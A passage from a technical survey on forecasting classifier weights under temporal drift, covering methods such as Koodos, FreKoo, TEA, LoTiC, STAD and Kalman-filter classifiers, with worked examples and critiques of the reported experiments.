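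A prompt can only steer what the frozen network has already learned. On 2-Moons, the prompting method had an error of 8.1%, against 3.2% for DRAIN. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that two-dimensional inputs produce a backbone that is hard to adapt. Contradictory labels in the pooled data may also contribute, since the backbone had an error of 25.2% before any prompting.

### Irregular dates

DRAIN moves in equal steps, but data often arrive at uneven intervals, for example after elections or storms. Cai, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Temporal Domain Generalization*, propose a method called Koodos for such data. It has a separate set of weights $\theta_i$ for each observed date $t_i$. An encoder compresses the weights into a short vector $z$, which follows a linear differential equation with a learned matrix $K$, the continuous-time form of a Koopman model:

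$$\frac{dz}{dt}=Kz, \qquad z(t)=e^{K(t-t_i)}\,z(t_i).$$

A decoder turns $z(t)$ back into weights. The gap $t-t_i$ can have any length, so the model can produce a classifier for any date.

Koodos trains the weights, the encoder, the decoder and $K$ together. For every pair of dates, it moves the earlier weights forward to the later date and compares them with the later weights, both in the compressed space and after decoding. It also tests the moved weights on the later data. Other loss terms penalise each $\theta_i$ for poor predictions on its own period and for poor reconstruction after compression.

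On a continuous version of 2-Moons, with irregular dates and a rotation of 18° per second, Koodos had an error of 2.8%, compared with 13.5% for pooled training and 53.2% for DRAIN. DRAIN was built to predict one step ahead and this test requires many, so the comparison puts it at a disadvantage. The training data span about 35 seconds, or one and three-quarter turns, and the test covers the next 15 seconds, so the model has to continue a cycle that the training data already cover in full. On the yearbook portraits the gain was smaller, with errors of 6.6% (±1.3 points) for Koodos and 8.6% (±1.0 points) for pooled training.

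### Slow and fast parts of a weight path

The weights fitted to a single period also contain noise from the limited sample. Forecasting from them as if they were exact can extend the noise along with the trend. Yu and colleagues address this with FreKoo, presented at NeurIPS 2025, and its August 2026 successor, FreKoo++.

FreKoo applies a discrete Fourier transform to each weight's path over the training periods to express it as a sum of cycles. It keeps the cycles with the largest average size across all weights, up to a preset share of the total, and extrapolates this part with a Koopman matrix. The remainder stays close to its last value, and a penalty discourages it from jumping between periods. Yu and colleagues call the first part low-frequency and the remainder high-frequency, but FreKoo selects cycles by size, so a large, fast cycle would count as "low-frequency". The Fourier transform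 also requires evenly spaced periods.

FreKoo++ drops the Fourier transform and fits the compressed path directly as a sum of modes:

$$z(t)=\mathrm{Re}\sum_{k}a_k\,e^{\lambda_k t}, \qquad \lambda_k=\sigma_k+i\omega_k.$$

Each mode has a complex eigenvalue $\lambda_k$. Its imaginary part $\omega_k$ sets how fast the mode oscillates, and its real part $\sigma_k$ sets how fast it grows or decays. Suppose that an electricity model has a mode with $\lambda=-0.05+2\pi i/12$ per month. With a starting size of 1, it follows

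$$e^{-0.05t}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi t}{12}\right).$$

| Months | Size of the swing | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.74 | −0.74 |
| 12 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 24 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

This is a yearly cycle whose amplitude falls to 55% of its starting value in 12 months, because $e^{-0.6}=0.55$. With $\sigma=0$ the cycle would repeat forever, and with $\sigma=+0.05$ its amplitude would grow by 82% a year.

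For the forecast, each mode receives a weight between 0 and 1 that says how far to treat it as lasting:

$$w_k = s\big(-\kappa_f(|\omega_k|-f_0)\big)\;s\big(-\kappa_d(-\sigma_k-d_0)\big),$$

where $s$ is the logistic function. The thresholds $f_0$ and $d_0$ are learned, and $\kappa_f$ and $\kappa_d$ set how sharp they are. FreKoo++ extrapolates the share $w_k$ of each mode and freezes the rest at the last observed date. With $f_0=1$, $d_0=0.2$ and a sharpness of 10, the yearly mode above has a weight of 0.81. A quarterly cycle that never decays has $\omega=2.09$ and a weight of almost zero, so the forecast would freeze it even though it is perfectly regular. The method thus relies on fast changes being mostly noise. Learning the thresholds from the data should help if that is not so.

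FreKoo++ had a lower error than FreKoo on five of the seven datasets with evenly spaced periods. FreKoo had a lower error on the other two, electricity demand (9.2% against 10.1%) and house prices (9.0 against 9.3).

The real parts of the eigenvalues matter a good deal, but the evidence on how to set them is mixed. Cai and colleagues found that on 2-Moons some of Koodos's learned eigenvalues had positive real parts. When they extended the forecast to 35 seconds, the weights left their spiral path. They then set $K=B-B^\top$ with a learned matrix $B$, which makes all the eigenvalues purely imaginary, and the path stayed regular for 85 seconds. But a neural network's weights need not rotate steadily even when its decision boundary does, and when Yu and colleagues tried the same restriction in FreKoo++ on their continuous 2-Moons test, the error rose from 1.3% to 9.7%.

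### Different weights for the same function

The main objection to modelling weight paths is that very different weights can produce the same classifier. Swapping two hidden neurons, together with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output. DRAIN's classifier for 2-Moons has two hidden layers of 50 neurons, and each layer has $50!$ possible orders, or about $3\times10^{64}$. In networks that use the common ReLU function, $\mathrm{relu}(x)=\max(0,x)$, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the output unchanged.

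Separately trained classifiers can therefore jump about even if the data stand still. Take a network with two hidden neurons,

$$f(x)=a_1\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1x)+a_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_2x),$$

and suppose that training finds the same function in two successive periods but with the neurons in the opposite order.

| Weights | $(w_1,a_1)$ | $(w_2,a_2)$ | $f(1)$ | $f(-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | (1, 1) | (−1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
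| Period 2 | (−1, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Halfway between them | (0, 1.5) | (0, 1.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Straight-line forecast for period 3 | (−3, 3) | (3, 0) | 0 | 9 |

If a network's hidden neurons are reordered, the forecast of its weights is badly wrong even though nothing has drifted. The early models by Kumagai and Iwata did not face this problem because they used linear classifiers, which have no hidden neurons.

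Cai and colleagues offer a theorem that the weights evolve continuously if the relation between inputs and labels does. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dg}{dt}=J\,\frac{d\theta}{dt},$$

where $g$ is the function that the network computes and $J$ contains its derivatives with respect to the weights. The proof solves this for $d\theta/dt$ by inverting $J$. An inverse exists only if every change in the weights changes the function. The doubling and halving of a ReLU neuron's weights violates this condition, so the proof does not cover such networks.

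A smooth path will often still exist. In the table, the network could have kept its period 1 weights. Training has to find such a path, and the methods encourage this in different ways. DRAIN produces every period's weights with the same decoder, so similar LSTM outputs give similar weights. Koodos and FreKoo train the weights together with their dynamics, and among equally accurate sets of weights, their losses are lower for the one that continues the path. This works best if the weights start out in matching order, because moving gradually from one order to another can pass through much worse classifiers, as in the third row.

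Koodos achieved a smooth path at least on 2-Moons, where a two-dimensional plot of its weights against time shows a regular spiral. The classifier is small and the drift is simple, so the plot does not show whether the weights of large networks would also follow a smooth path.

### Averaging models from different periods

Generating every weight of a model with billions of them is impractical. Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, forecast only how to mix a few existing models. Their method, TEA, has four stages:

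1. Ordinary training on the pooled data gives a base model.
2. Starting from the base model, the method fine-tunes on one period after another, from the latest back to the earliest. A penalty keeps the weights from moving far. Each period yields an "expert".
3. Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which the experts differ most. A standard time-series model, ARIMA, forecasts the position of the future model along each direction.
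4. The final model is a weighted average of the experts' weights.

If expert $i$ lies at a distance $d_i$ from the forecast position, its share of the average is

$$\alpha_i=\frac{(d_{\max}-d_i)^r}{\sum_j(d_{\max}-d_j)^r}.$$

All the shares are positive or zero, so the average always lies between the experts. Suppose three experts lie at positions 0, 1 and 2 along a single direction and the forecast is 3. With $r=1$ their shares are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and the average lies at 1.67. With $r=5$ it lies at 1.97. TEA therefore uses its forecast to choose among past models and does not continue the trend beyond the latest one. This limits how much the forecast can improve or worsen the result.

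The common base model and the small updates also address the objection about equivalent weights. The experts start with their neurons in the same order, and small updates are unlikely to change it, so averaging their weights is meaningful.

Liu and colleagues tested TEA on seven image and text datasets. Average accuracy in the future periods was:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pooled training | 72.7% |
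| Expert for the last period | 74.1% |
| Equal average of the experts | 74.6% |
| TEA | 75.8% |
| TEA with the shares in reverse order | 70.1% |

Training took 1.33 times as long as ordinary training. Using the forecast shares instead of an equal average adds 1.2 points. The check with reversed shares shows that the order of the periods matters, but a simple rule that favoured recent experts, with no forecasting, would also pass it.

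Shuffling the training periods separates the effect of averaging from the effect of time. On the yearbook portraits, accuracy was 88.5% with pooled training, 95.5% for TEA with shuffled periods and 96.0% for TEA with the periods in the correct order, so almost all of the gain comes from fine-tuning and averaging. On satellite images, the corresponding accuracies were 59.8%, 60.9% and 62.5%, so the correct order accounts for more than half of the gain.

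### A small core inside a large model

*Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* proposes LoTiC, a method that does extrapolate. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a large model by training relatively few parameters. LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, $BA$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 17 million.

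Forecasting a separate $B_t$ and $A_t$ for each period would bring back the ambiguity in the weights. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$B_tA_t=(B_tR)(R^{-1}A_t),$$

so infinitely many pairs give the same update. LoTiC shares $B$ and $A$ across all periods and puts a small square matrix between them:

$$W_t=W+B\,F_t\,A, \qquad F_t=e^{tM}.$$

With a rank of 8, $F_t$ has 64 entries. The learned matrix $M$ determines how $F_t$ changes over time, much as $K$ does in Koodos. If $B$ and $A$ have full rank, different cores always give different updates, so the path of $F_t$ is well defined.

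The saving is large because the forecasting part no longer grows with the size of the whole adapter. The paper also applied DRAIN, Koodos and FreKoo to LoRA adapters for DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters. The errors are averages over the five future periods of its Rotating 2-Moons test.

| Method | Trainable parameters | Training time | Future error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on pooled data | 225,026 | 10 s | 18.5% |
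| DRAIN on LoRA weights | 116 million | 165 s | 21.4% |
| Koodos on LoRA weights | 466 million | 580 s | 11.9% |
| FreKoo on LoRA weights | 697 million | 150 s | 11.8% |
| LoTiC | 226,178 | 82 s | 0.6% |

Koodos predicted the first future period well, but its boundary then stopped turning, while LoTiC's kept turning through all five future periods. The boundary's orientations in these periods had not occurred in training, unlike those in Koodos's own continuous test. With the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, LoTiC needed only 6,144 more parameters than LoRA and had an error of 0.9%.

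The gains are smaller on real text. When classifying news headlines with LLaMA-3, LoTiC had an error of 19.0%, compared with 19.3% for pooled training. When classifying scientific papers by subject, its error was 42.6%, worse than the 41.8% from plain fine-tuning on each period in turn. A possible reason is that a large language model already contains most of the information the drift would provide. Changes in the news are also less regular than a rotation.

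An experiment on the yearbook portraits varied which part of the adapter changes with time.

| Adapter | Error |
|---|---|
| $BA$, fixed | 13.8% |
| $B_tA_t$ | 51.5% |
| $BA_t$ | 51.5% |
| $B_tA$ | 33.3% |
| $BF_tA$ (LoTiC) | 9.3% |

With two classes, an error of 51.5% is no better than guessing. Equivalent weights may be part of the reason $B_tA_t$ fails. But in $B_tA$, only one $B_t$ gives any particular update, provided the shared matrix $A$ has full rank, and the error is still 33.3%. The number of weights to forecast must therefore matter too. With only 20 training periods, thousands of weights can follow many different paths that fit the past equally well, while a core of 64 numbers has much less freedom.

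The theory behind the shared matrices offers limited support. It shows that separately updated adapters stay close to a common subspace, but one of its assumptions is that training keeps pulling them back towards it.

### Forecasts with and without a distribution

Koodos, FreKoo, FreKoo++, TEA, LoTiC and the prompting method all produce a single set of weights or a single prompt for a given future date. DRAIN's equations describe a distribution, but its training gives no reason to expect that distribution to be realistic. The margins reported with these methods' error rates show how much results vary between training runs, not how uncertain the forecast is for a particular future period.

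The difference affects the predicted probabilities. Suppose the forecast for the rotating boundary is an arrow at 90°, and a new input lies 10° inside the positive side. A point forecast puts it in the positive class with certainty. If the forecast angle has a standard deviation of 20°, the probability that the input is positive is 69%.

Kumagai and Iwata's linear models attach a variance to each future weight, as do filters that track only the last layer of a network. For a whole network, the posterior is harder to describe, because every reordering of the neurons adds another equally probable set of weights. These sets all make the same predictions, so an approximation can concentrate on one of them without losing anything. Averaging predictions across the sets is also safe, but averaging the weights would be a mistake, as the two-neuron example showed.

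Drift-Resilient TabPFN, which Helli, Schnurr and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the predictions without ever representing the weights. It is a transformer for tables of data, and its training uses only simulated datasets:

1. The simulation draws a random structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of some of the others plus noise. One variable serves as the label and others as the inputs.
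2. A second random causal model determines how the parameters of the first change over time.
3. The two together generate rows of data at a series of dates.
4. The transformer receives the earlier rows with their labels and the later rows without them. It predicts the missing labels, and training reduces its log loss.

The transformer is trained on a very large number of such datasets, and its weights are then fixed. For a real problem, it reads the whole labelled history and the new inputs, and outputs class probabilities in one forward pass. There is no further training, so it fits a drift model to the new data during that pass.

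The log loss explains why the output approximates a Bayesian answer. Suppose that, among all the simulated histories that look like the present one, 70% of rows like the new one turn out to be positive. The output with the lowest expected loss is then 70%. In general the best output is

$$p(y\mid x,t,D_{1:T})=\int p(y\mid x,\theta_t)\;p(\theta_t\mid D_{1:T})\,d\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ now stands for the parameters of the causal model at time $t$. The integral averages over every drift that is compatible with the history, in proportion to its probability under the simulation. The objection about equivalent weights does not apply, because two sets of parameters that generate the same data simply contribute the same prediction.

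On 18 synthetic and real datasets, Drift-Resilient TabPFN had an average accuracy of 0.744, compared with 0.688 for the strongest baseline, and its probabilities were better calibrated. It is suited to small and medium-sized tables, so it does not replace the methods for images and text. Its uncertainty estimates also depend on the simulated drifts, so it can be confidently wrong if real data change in a way that the simulation rarely produces, as a Kalman filter can with the wrong $q$.

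## Updating the drifting state after deployment

Almost all the forecasts so far use no data from the target period. A deployed classifier does receive inputs from that period, even if nobody labels them, and these inputs can correct the forecast. Let $W_t$ be the state of the classifier in period $t$ and $H_t$ the batch of unlabelled inputs, or the features that a network computes from them. Bayes' rule gives

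$$p(W_t\mid H_{1:t}) \;\propto\; p(H_t\mid W_t)\;p(W_t\mid H_{1:t-1}).$$

The first factor is the evidence in the new batch, and the last is the forecast, which now serves as a prior. A Kalman filter also alternates between forecasting and updating, but here the evidence is weaker because the new batch has no class labels.

Test-time adaptation means updating a model after deployment, using the new data it receives. Most methods either recompute the statistics used to normalise the network's layers or adjust the network so that its predictions become more confident. They generally treat the new data as coming from a single different distribution, without modelling how that distribution changes from batch to batch.

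### One moving prototype per class

Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2024), in *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models*, introduced a method called STAD that does model the movement. It freezes the whole network except the last layer. That layer has one weight vector per class, and a class's score is the inner product of its vector with the features $h$ of the input. STAD treats each vector as a "prototype", the centre of the cluster that the class forms in feature space, and lets it move:

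1. **Starting point.** The prototypes begin at the trained last-layer weights.
2. **Transition.** Each prototype has its own Markov prior, $p(w_{t,k}\mid w_{t-1,k})$.
3. **Mixture.** Each example in the batch comes from one of the $K$ clusters, but the label is unknown, so the model adds up the possibilities:

$$p(h_{t,n}\mid W_t)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_{t,k}\;p(h_{t,n}\mid w_{t,k}),$$

where $\pi_{t,k}$ is the proportion of class $k$ in the batch.

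4. **Expectation–maximisation (EM).** The first half of this algorithm estimates how likely each example is to belong to each class, and where the prototypes probably are. The second half re-estimates the class proportions and, in some runs, the noise levels.
5. **Prediction.** The estimated prototypes become the new last layer, which classifies the same batch.

The EM step covers the current batch and, by default, the previous three. Older prototypes in this window therefore get smoothing estimates, while the newest gets a filtering estimate.

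STAD needs neither the source data nor gradients through the network. In the 2025 journal version, Schirmer and colleagues note that it would work even if a provider supplied only the features through an interface.

### Gaussian and spherical versions

If the transition and the clusters are Gaussian, the model is a mixture of $K$ Kalman filters. The other version scales every feature vector to length 1, so that only its direction counts, and uses the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the Gaussian on a sphere:

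$$p(h\mid w_k) = C(\kappa)\,\exp(\kappa\, w_k^\top h).$$

A higher concentration $\kappa$ means a tighter cluster, and $C(\kappa)$ makes the density integrate to 1. The costs differ greatly when there are many features:

| | Gaussian | von Mises–Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| Transition | A learned matrix for each class, plus noise | Previous position, plus noise |
| Computing time, for $D$ features | Grows with $D^3$ | Grows with $D$ |
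| Order of parameters | $KD^2$ | $KD$ |
| 2 classes, 32 features | 2,048 | 64 |
| 62 classes, 1,024 features | 65 million | 63,000 |

The spherical version has a complication of its own. If a prototype has a von Mises–Fisher distribution and takes a random step, its new distribution is no longer of that type, so the exact posterior has no simple form. STAD therefore uses variational EM. It gives each prototype in each period its own von Mises–Fisher distribution and each example its own class probabilities, and treats them all as independent. For the newest batch, the estimated direction of a prototype is that of

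$$\kappa^{\text{trans}}\,\bar w_{t-1,k} + \kappa^{\text{ems}}\sum_n \lambda_{n,k}\,h_{t,n},$$

where $\bar w_{t-1,k}$ is the previous estimate and $\lambda_{n,k}$ is the probability that example $n$ belongs to class $k$. The two concentrations play the part of the Kalman gain. Suppose that $\kappa^{\text{trans}}=1000$, $\kappa^{\text{ems}}=100$, the previous estimate is a unit vector pointing at 0°, and the examples that clearly belong to the class point at 20°. One such example moves the prototype by 1.8°, ten move it by 10° and a hundred by 18.2°.

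With equal class proportions and a shared $\kappa$, the probability that an example belongs to cluster $k$ is

$$\frac{\exp(\kappa\,w_k^\top h)}{\sum_j\exp(\kappa\,w_j^\top h)},$$

which is the formula of an ordinary last layer, apart from the factor $\kappa$. That factor changes the confidence of a prediction without changing which class comes first. This is why cluster centres can replace the trained weights.

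The spherical transition is a random walk, so its forecast is always the last known position. The Gaussian version could in principle use its matrices to continue a trend, but a few batches contain far too few transitions to determine a 32 × 32 matrix.

### Results on three drifting datasets

Schirmer and colleagues tested STAD on the yearbook portraits, split at 1970 as in *Wild-Time*, and on two other collections. EVIS contains search-engine images of ten kinds of vehicles and electronic products, with images from 2009–2011 used for training and 2012–2020 for testing. FMoW-Time contains satellite images with 62 types of land use, with images from 2002–2012 used for training and 2013–2017 for testing.

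Each method received the test images in two orders. In one, the images were shuffled within each period, so every batch mixed classes. In the other, they were sorted by class, so a batch might contain almost only airports. The table gives accuracy averaged over three trained source models. "Batch norm" recomputes normalisation statistics, while LAME and T3A, like STAD, change only how the last layer assigns classes.

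| Dataset | Order | Source model | Batch norm | LAME | T3A | STAD, spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | Shuffled | 81.3% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Yearbook | Sorted | 81.3% | 70.5% | 82.7% | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| EVIS | Shuffled | 56.6% | 45.7% | 56.7% | 57.6% | 56.7% |
| EVIS | Sorted | 56.6% | 14.5% | 69.4% | 57.3% | 62.1% |
| FMoW-Time | Shuffled | 68.9% | 67.6% | 68.3% | 66.8% | 68.9% |
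| FMoW-Time | Sorted | 68.9% | 10.1% | 83.1% | 66.8% | 86.3% |

On the yearbooks, the Gaussian version did slightly better still, with 86.2% on shuffled portraits. The standard deviation between the three runs fell from 4.2 points for the source models to 0.8, which suggests that STAD mainly improved the weaker models. The yearbook results are the clearest evidence that STAD can follow real drift. On shuffled images from the other two collections, accuracy barely changed, rising by 0.1 points on EVIS and falling by less than 0.1 on FMoW-Time.

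The 17-point gain on sorted satellite images probably has little to do with the passage of years. Schirmer and colleagues ran the same comparison on ImageNetV2, a re-collected test set of ordinary photographs with no drift over time. STAD scored 62.4% on shuffled images, below the source model's 63.2%, but 81.5% on sorted ones. When most images in a batch share a class, grouping them corrects the outliers, whatever their dates. LAME, which has no model of dynamics, gets most of the same benefit on FMoW-Time and a larger one on EVIS. Streams in which neighbouring examples share a class do exist, as when a camera films one object for a while, but complete sorting is an extreme case.

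STAD is also useful when data are scarce. With a single image per batch, it reached 84.3% accuracy on shuffled portraits and 71.2% on sorted satellite images, while recomputing normalisation statistics from one satellite image at a time reduced accuracy to 3.5%. But on artificially corrupted photographs, methods that adapt the whole network reached up to 88.2%, compared with 77.0% for STAD. Blur or noise damages the features before they reach the last layer, and moving the prototypes cannot repair them.

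One limitation of these figures is that Schirmer and colleagues tuned every method separately for each dataset and order and reported the best setting, which is impossible without test labels. STAD is also slow on larger problems. On FMoW-Time, it took 31 times as long per batch as the unadapted model, compared with 2.9 times for LAME, although the code was not optimised for speed.

### Removing the transition model

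To test whether the dynamics matter, Schirmer and colleagues removed the transition model and fitted a separate mixture to each batch.

| Version | Yearbook | FMoW-Time | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical, with transition | 85.5% | 86.3% | 77.0% |
| Spherical, without | 61.0% | 68.9% | 73.6% |
| Gaussian, with transition | 86.2% | – | – |
| Gaussian, without | 57.8% | – | – |

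The FMoW-Time column may mix results from sorted and shuffled images. The full method's 86.3% comes from sorted images, while the yearbook figures come from shuffled ones. The figure without the transition, 68.87%, exactly matches the full method's accuracy on shuffled satellite images. If it also comes from shuffled images, removing the transition did not lower accuracy there. It could still be a result for sorted images, because its margin of error differs from the full method's, and because the version without a transition also scored about the same as the source model on the corrupted photographs. Until someone reruns the experiment, the apparent drop of 17 points is weak evidence that the transition helps.

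The drop on the yearbooks is large and consistent across both versions, but it has two possible causes, because the transition both tracks movement and ties each cluster to a class. Nothing makes a mixture fitted freely to one year's portraits split them by gender. It may separate light photographs from dark ones instead, and the accuracy of 61.0%, far below that of the source model, suggests a split of this sort. The ablation does not include a version that pulls every batch's prototypes towards the original weights without linking successive batches, which would show how much of the benefit comes from tracking.

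Later methods also carry estimates from batch to batch. *BayesTTA* (2025) applies this to vision-language models, which classify images by comparing them with text. It models each class as a drifting Gaussian and updates it with incremental EM, which accumulates summary statistics and doesn't need to store images. If these statistics never discount old batches, new batches change the estimates less and less, as with the plain average in the random-walk example. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) learns the transition dynamics from the test stream, whereas earlier combinations of filters and neural networks learned theirs in long offline training.

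### Errors that confirm themselves

A mixture model fits the data equally well if two clusters swap labels. Only the prior makes the correct labelling more probable, so correct labelling depends on each prototype being close to the right cluster when a batch arrives.

Suppose two classes form tight clusters on opposite sides of a circle, at 0° and 180°, and both turn by 18° per period. A method that updates every period follows them easily. But suppose the system goes offline and the clusters have turned by 108° when the next batch arrives. The first class is now at 108°, which is 72° from the second class's prototype and 108° from its own. EM therefore assigns each cluster to the wrong class and moves each prototype to the centre of the wrong cluster. Every prediction is then wrong, even though the model fits the data very well and the classifier is confident. Updating on later batches reinforces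 the error.

The labels can swap even without a gap in the data. If the update gives the old prototype too much weight, the prototype lags further and further behind the cluster until the labels swap. In this example, that happens when the new examples have less than about a third of the old prototype's weight, so with the concentrations used above, each class needs at least four examples per period. A prior that continued the rotation would put the prototypes in the right place before the batch arrived, and far fewer examples would be enough. Forecasting therefore remains useful even when new inputs are available.

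Several methods include partial safeguards. T3A computes its prototypes only from examples that it classifies with high confidence. *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (Huang, Liu and colleagues) reduces the influence of uncertain examples and pulls the estimates towards the original model's predictions. *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026) describes recent methods that treat the weight updates from entropy minimisation as noisy and apply a Bayesian filter to them.

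Filtering can average out random errors, but the swapped clusters produce the same error every time. Selecting confident examples does not help either, because the model is most confident about examples at the centre of the wrong cluster. Pulling towards the original model limits the damage, but also limits how much legitimate drift the method can follow. Schirmer and colleagues suggest watching how far apart the prototypes are, since their spread fell along with accuracy on corrupted photographs. That could warn of clusters that begin to overlap, but not of a swap, which leaves the prototypes as far apart as before.

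### Concept shift that the inputs do not show

No method can detect every shift from unlabelled data, which are samples from $P_t(x)$. If $P_t(y\mid x)$ changes while $P_t(x)$ stays the same, the unlabelled data have the same distribution as they would with no change, so any method produces the same classifier in both cases. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood $p(H_t\mid W_t)$ is then the same for every $W_t$, so the posterior equals the forecast however large the batch is.

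The straight boundary that turns by 18° per period is such a case, because the data points are spread evenly in all directions. Even a million new unlabelled points would not show that the boundary had moved. Similarly, loan applicants could have the same incomes and professions as before but default more often.

Many real concept shifts also change the distribution of the inputs. As smiles in the yearbooks widened, the whole distribution of smile widths moved along with the best cut-off, and prototypes can follow that movement. In Rotating 2-Moons, the two crescents turn together with the boundary between them. STAD relies on this link. Schirmer and colleagues assume that the inputs shift and that the classes still form clusters. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that real shifts often combine changes in the inputs with changes in the class proportions,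 and lists unreliable self-supervision as a weakness of methods that adapt a trained model without labels.

At the other extreme, a change in the inputs can be obvious but require no action. *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* points out that a change in $P(x)$ does not affect a model that is correct for every possible input. Adapting such a model can only make it worse, which may partly explain why so many methods in the table scored below the source model.

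### When labels arrive afterwards

Labels solve both problems, even if they arrive after the prediction, as when a bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted. The classifier's weights can then be the hidden state of an ordinary filter, with the labels as its measurements.

Titsias, Galashov and colleagues (2023), in *Kalman Filter for Online Classification of Non-Stationary Data*, do this for the last layer. Each class's weight vector $w$ changes according to

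$$w_n = \gamma\,w_{n-1} + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\;\sigma_w\,\epsilon_n, \qquad \epsilon_n\sim N(0,I).$$

With $\gamma=1$ the weights are constant, and with $\gamma=0$ they are redrawn at every step. At $\gamma=0.999$, half of the old value remains after about 690 steps. The prior variance stays at $\sigma_w^2$ however long the stream runs, whereas in a random walk it would grow.

The Kalman equations require Gaussian measurements, but class labels are not Gaussian. The method therefore treats each label as a one-hot vector with Gaussian noise when it updates the weights, and uses the usual softmax formula for predictions. All classes share one covariance matrix, so an update with $m$ features and $K$ classes takes on the order of $Km+m^2$ operations. With 2,048 features and 713 classes, that is about 6 million operations, compared with 3 billion if every class had its own matrix.

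The filter also learns $\gamma$, adjusting it after each label to make such labels more probable. Titsias and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For each group of ten images, the filter predicted the labels before receiving them. In one test they shuffled all the images, and in the other they presented the classes ten at a time.

| Features | $\gamma$ | Shuffled | Ten classes at a time |
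|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, random | 1 | 10.9% | 12.1% |
| Fixed, random | 0.999 | 9.2% | 31.9% |
| Fixed, random | Learned | 11.4% | 32.7% |
| Trained along the way | 1 | 16.4% | 44.5% |
| Trained along the way | 0.999 | 15.9% | 50.5% |
| Trained along the way | Learned | 16.9% | 51.2% |

Forgetting at a fixed rate hurts performance when nothing changes, while the learned rate does well whether or not the data changes. The learned $\gamma$ often dropped when a new set of classes began. But these changes are abrupt and old classes never return, so forgetting helps more here than it would under gradual drift. A more natural test used 37 million photographs taken over nine years, each labelled with the place where it was taken. The learned $\gamma$ beat every fixed value on this test, including 1. A filter that also trained its features from scratch stored no examples, yet it matched ordinary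 online training that replayed stored ones.

*Low-rank extended Kalman filtering for online learning of neural networks* (Chang, Durán-Martín and colleagues, 2023) extends the filter to all the weights of a network. An extended Kalman filter replaces the network at each step with a linear approximation around its current weights. For the paper's network of 648,010 weights, the full covariance matrix would have 420 billion entries, so the method, LO-FI, stores the inverse of that matrix as a diagonal plus a few columns that hold the most important directions. With ten columns, this requires storing about 7 million numbers, and adding more columns brought little benefit.

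One test of LO-FI used pictures of clothing whose rotation angle wandered slowly and at random around 45°. LO-FI adapted faster than diagonal filters and gradient descent with a replay buffer. The filter follows one set of weights gradually, so reordered neurons are not a problem.

Neither filter extrapolates a trend. Each filter's best forecast is its last estimate multiplied by $\gamma$, and in a linear classifier without a constant term, shrinking all the weights by the same factor lowers the confidence but doesn't move the boundary. This matters little when each label arrives straight after its prediction, as in these experiments. If labels took three periods to arrive, the newest labelled boundary in the rotating example would be 54° out of date, and even a filter that had estimated it perfectly would mislabel 30% of the points. Titsias and colleagues suggest that future work explore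 transitions that depend on more than one past state.

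## How far ahead a learned drift can be extended

A classifier that gets no updates becomes less accurate as the data move away from its last training period. If consecutive domains lie close together, this can happen only gradually. A convenient measure of closeness is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

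### What small steps guarantee

If the total variation between consecutive domains is at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of any event, including a classification error, can rise by at most $\varepsilon$ per step. Total variation satisfies the triangle inequality, so after $h$ steps the error rate can rise by at most $h\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $h=6$ this is 0.30, so a classifier with a 10% error rate in the last training period could reach 40% six periods later. After 20 steps the bound is 1, so it no longer limits the error rate.

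The bound can be exact. When the straight boundary from the earlier examples turns by 18° each period, a tenth of the points change their label, so $\varepsilon=0.1$. The last period's classifier then mislabels exactly $0.1h$ of the points after $h$ periods, for $h$ up to ten.

Qin and colleagues give the KL divergence as an example of the distance in their definition of the task, but it does not satisfy the triangle inequality. For Gaussians of variance 1 with means 0, 1 and 2, the divergence is 0.5 between neighbours but 2 between the outer two. Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, converts a limit on KL into a limit on total variation, which does satisfy the triangle inequality. A limit of 0.005 nats per step keeps the total variation per step below 0.05. Limiting KL also excludes some gradual drifts. The divergence is infinite for the turning boundary, because some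 labelled points that occur in one period are impossible in the next.

### Two futures for one past

Suppose the boundary has turned by 18° in every training period. It could keep turning or turn back at the same speed, and both futures satisfy the limit $\varepsilon=0.1$. The training data are the same for both, so any given method makes the same forecast in both. After $h$ periods, for $h$ up to five, the two boundaries are $36h$ degrees apart and label a share $0.2h$ of the points differently. Any classifier mislabels each of those points in one of the two futures, so in at least one future it mislabels a share of at least $0.1h$ of all points.

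Reusing the last classifier guarantees an error of at most $0.1h$. If bounded drift is the only assumption, no forecast can guarantee a lower error, even with unlimited data from every training period. To do better, a method needs an assumption that rules out one of the futures or makes it improbable. For example, the $\lambda$-consistency condition with a small $\lambda$ rules out the reversal, and a constant-velocity prior with little noise makes it improbable.

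Evenly spaced training dates create a further ambiguity for continuous-time models. A boundary that turns by 18° per period and one that turns by 378° coincide at every whole period, but halfway between two periods they point in opposite directions. Irregular dates or a limit on the speed of turning can resolve this.

### The theory of drifting concepts

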